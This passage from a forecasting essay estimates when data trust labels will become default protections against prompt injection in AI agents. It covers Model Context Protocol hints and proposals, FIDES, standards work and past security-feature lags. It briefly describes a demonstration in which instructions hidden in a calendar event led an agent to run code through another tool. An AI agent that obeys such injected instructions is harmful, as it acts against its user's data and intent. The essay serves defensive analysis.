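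Microsoft's FIDES became an opt-in feature of Agent Framework in May 2026, which provides a later starting point for checking these estimates. At the speed of auto mode, it would have become a default by October 2026, but it is still experimental. Linux's full reference-count checks were optional for between two and three years, which would give a date between mid-2028 and early 2029. On Windows, non-executable memory was still opt-in for most 32-bit programs after nearly five years, which would put FIDES past March 2031. The Linux and Windows dates are both later than the 2027 estimate based on ASLR, and the 2030 estimate based on the canary falls between them.

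### The shared protocol

The closest equivalent to GCC for agents is the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting them to tools. Since March 2025, toolmakers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, such as whether it only reads data and whether it interacts with the outside world. If a hint is missing, the agent's software is supposed to assume the riskier answer.

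A March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) recounts the argument over these hints. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how anyone could use a flag they knew they could not trust. A malicious tool server can describe a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. The maintainers compromised by calling every flag a hint and telling developers to distrust hints from servers they don't trust. Data labels have the same weakness. CaMeL's guarantee depends on labels that its own software assigns, so a label format alone would not provide it.

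The existing hints describe tools, while a proposal by engineers from GitHub and OpenAI would let servers mark the data they return, for example as private. The proposal was a draft in March 2026, and in late November it was still not on the Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals. A group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and Anthropic is discussing the subject, but the protocol's rules allow it only to make recommendations.

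The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on November 16, has five priority areas, and the planned work does not include trust labels. Proposals outside those areas will probably wait longer and need a stronger case. The next release is due on March 30, 2027, and the maintainers' review for it closes in mid-January. After that, they plan a release every six months, with planning starting eight months before each one, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Labels are therefore unlikely to enter the core standard before the September 28, 2027 release. If they miss the planning for that release, which begins in late January, the next opportunity is March 2028.

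An extension could be quicker. The events extension is dated October 5, 2026, and was final by late November. But extensions are optional, and most tool makers have ignored the protocol's existing option to state who a piece of content is for and how important it is. The maintainers may remove that feature. About 17% of the users of GitHub's tool server turn on its read-only mode, close to the share of GitHub users who had two-factor authentication while it was voluntary.

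### Reasons to expect shorter lags

Many agents run on their vendor's servers, so a new default can reach every user the same day. Tools that people install on their own computers can still face the kind of delay that slowed canaries. Device makers using old build tools could wait 13 years for canaries that GCC's maintainers had already accepted.

Fewer organizations also have to agree, because the companies in the discussion group make both agents and tools, and a handful of them could label a good part of what people use. Some have started adding labels. GitHub's tool server has functions that label issues, commits, files and other results, according to documentation on pkg.go.dev, a site for Go packages. Several of these functions depend only on whether the repository is private.

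AI can write that sort of code. Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries, announced in October 2026, were much harder to produce. The protocol's maintainers plan to test whether they can generate a complete software development kit, including examples, from the specification. A model could similarly draft labels for thousands of tools. Someone who knows each tool would still have to check which results an outsider could have written, because a wrong label either leaves a gap in the protection or blocks legitimate work. Wang and colleagues cite a system for generating an agent's safety rules that missed nearly 30% of the necessary ones.

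### Reasons to expect longer lags

C compilers were a fairly stable target for canaries, although internal changes to GCC forced StackGuard's developers to rewrite their patch twice. The interface between agents and tools has changed faster. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 revision was its largest since launch, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, and it removed the opening exchange and session identifier that earlier connections used. It also introduced a formal policy for retiring old features. The proposal for that policy quotes an earlier principle that removing anything was "nearly impossible", which is a good reason to be slow to add a label format that might be wrong.

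There are also many tools, with Forkast reporting more than 10,000 active public servers in July 2026. Labeling the popular ones first would help, but the danger depends on the combination a user has connected. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the worst combination, in which an agent can read private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. In one demonstration, researchers hid instructions in a calendar event. The agent read them through a calendar tool and acted on them through another tool that ran code. Neither tool's maker could have known which other tools the user would connect.

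A company that runs both the agent and the tools can avoid waiting by adding labels in a private format. The protocol's maintainers encourage this for trying out ideas, but other companies' agents will ignore a format they don't recognize. A private format could also delay wider adoption. Linux distributions shipped an early interface for indirect branch tracking that the kernel's developers later rejected, and the dispute helped keep the feature from ordinary programs for years.

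Finally, agent protections need repeated testing. A canary check gives the same result every time, but the success rate of an attack, or the share of tasks an agent completes, can change whenever the vendor replaces the model, which happens every few months. Zhang points out that people expect a defense to work across many models, and that one defense can weaken another. Label checks avoid part of this problem because the same labels and policy always produce the same decision. This consistency matters if designers follow Microsoft's advice to assume that an injection can make an agent do anything a user's prompt could. But how much useful work the agent can still do under those checks depends on the model, so vendors would have to measure it again after each model change.

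### Will faster AI progress shorten the wait?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they see a widening gap between its abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. But they think people and organizations will limit how fast society changes. If they are right, past lags between prototype and default should remain a fair guide, because most of them came from organizations.

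Recent AI forecasts give reason for caution about long estimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Expert forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that in July. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

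So organizations can adopt useful products quickly, but protections are harder to sell than capabilities. A customer who pays for a better model benefits immediately. Someone who labels a tool gains little until agents check the labels, and even then the benefit is an attack that doesn't happen. A better model is also mostly one company's work, while labels require both tool makers and agent developers to act. Protections are harder to test, too, because an instruction like "deal with my emails" doesn't specify which emails the user wanted sent, whereas a mathematics problem has an answer to check against.

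AI engineering could have removed part of the canary's lag. An intern wrote the prototype in a few days, and GCC's maintainers accepted Henderson's rewrite within two months of seeing it. The other eight years went mostly to objections, rewrites for a moving compiler, tests on unusual machines, and finding someone the maintainers trusted. AI could have done much of the rewriting and testing, but it could not have made the maintainers want the feature. Todd's evidence therefore justifies allowing less time for writing the code for labels, but not for reaching agreement on them.

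Better models could still speed up that agreement indirectly. As agents get access to more accounts and do more without supervision, a successful injection does more damage, so more companies may decide that labels are worth the effort.

### The adjusted estimate

| Milestone for labels | From past cases | After adjustment | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default in one vendor's agent | Mid-2027 to mid-2030 | 2027 to 2029 | Opt-in versions exist; GitHub controls every part it needs |
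| Available in the shared protocol | Spring 2033 to 2034 | Late 2027 to 2030 | A draft exists and releases come every six months, but labels are not a priority |
| On by default across other companies' tools | Early 2036 to 2039 | 2031 to 2036 | No new hardware, and AI can help, but thousands of tools need labels |

The adjustments are judgments, and the one for the protocol is the most debatable. It subtracts four to about five and a half years because the protocol's maintainers publish a new standard twice a year and two large companies helped write the draft. A skeptic could answer that Etoh also had a working patch and willing users, but still waited more than four years for GCC to accept a different version.

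All three ranges assume that labels succeed, which they may not. The protocol's maintainers report that developers of highly independent agents find confirmation requests a nuisance and rely on sandboxes instead. If sandboxes, training and intent checks keep losses tolerable, vendors may never make labels a default, and labels could remain a feature for a few cautious businesses.

### Standards, procurement and law

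An outside requirement could break the deadlock between tool makers and agent makers. Pfleeger describes a standard division of potential adopters in which the last 16% adopt a technology only when they are sure it will work or when a manager or customer orders them to. The US Department of Defense gave such an order when it made Ada its standard programming language. A large customer could do the same for labels by refusing to buy unlabeled tools. But Pfleeger also warns that mandates can come before good evidence. The British Ministry of Defence required formal methods for safety-critical systems when there was little proof that they helped.

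No such requirement for labels is close. NIST has a program on standards for AI agents, and the law firm Pillsbury thinks it could eventually influence what organizations demand from their suppliers. On November 9, NIST (2026) published a draft list of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, with comments open until December 18. The draft is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary, so a purchasing rule based on it would be at least two steps away.

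NIST is also working on how to identify an agent and decide what it may do, the subject of a series that includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The protocol's roadmap makes agent identity a priority too. Identity could help a tool reject an unauthorized agent, but it would not stop an authorized one from following instructions in a stranger's email. Progress on identity should therefore not count as progress on labels.

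The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could encourage the use of labels if the standards written under it list them as a way to reduce risk. A draft standard for operating systems already lists formal verification this way.

### Signs that would move the estimate

- **Late January 2027:** planning begins for the protocol's September release. If the maintainers take up the label proposal, its date moves to the early end of the range. If it is still missing when planning for March 2028 begins in late July, 2029 or later becomes more likely.
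- **A change in FIDES's status:** Microsoft could drop the "experimental" warning or turn the labels on for new projects. Turning them on would reach the first milestone.
- **Competing formats:** if two large vendors ship labels that don't work together, the last milestone could slip by years.
- **A purchasing rule:** a government or very large company that requires labeled tools would bring the last milestone forward, probably to within a few years of the rule.
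- **A strong adaptive test:** if attackers who know the labels and policies still fail against a complete system, vendors have a better reason to accept the lost tasks. If they succeed, designers may have to start again.
- **A serious theft through prompt injection:** Linux's developers turned on page-table isolation within weeks once Meltdown made it urgent, because the code already existed. Vendors with working labels could react as quickly, but they could not label everyone else's tools in that time.
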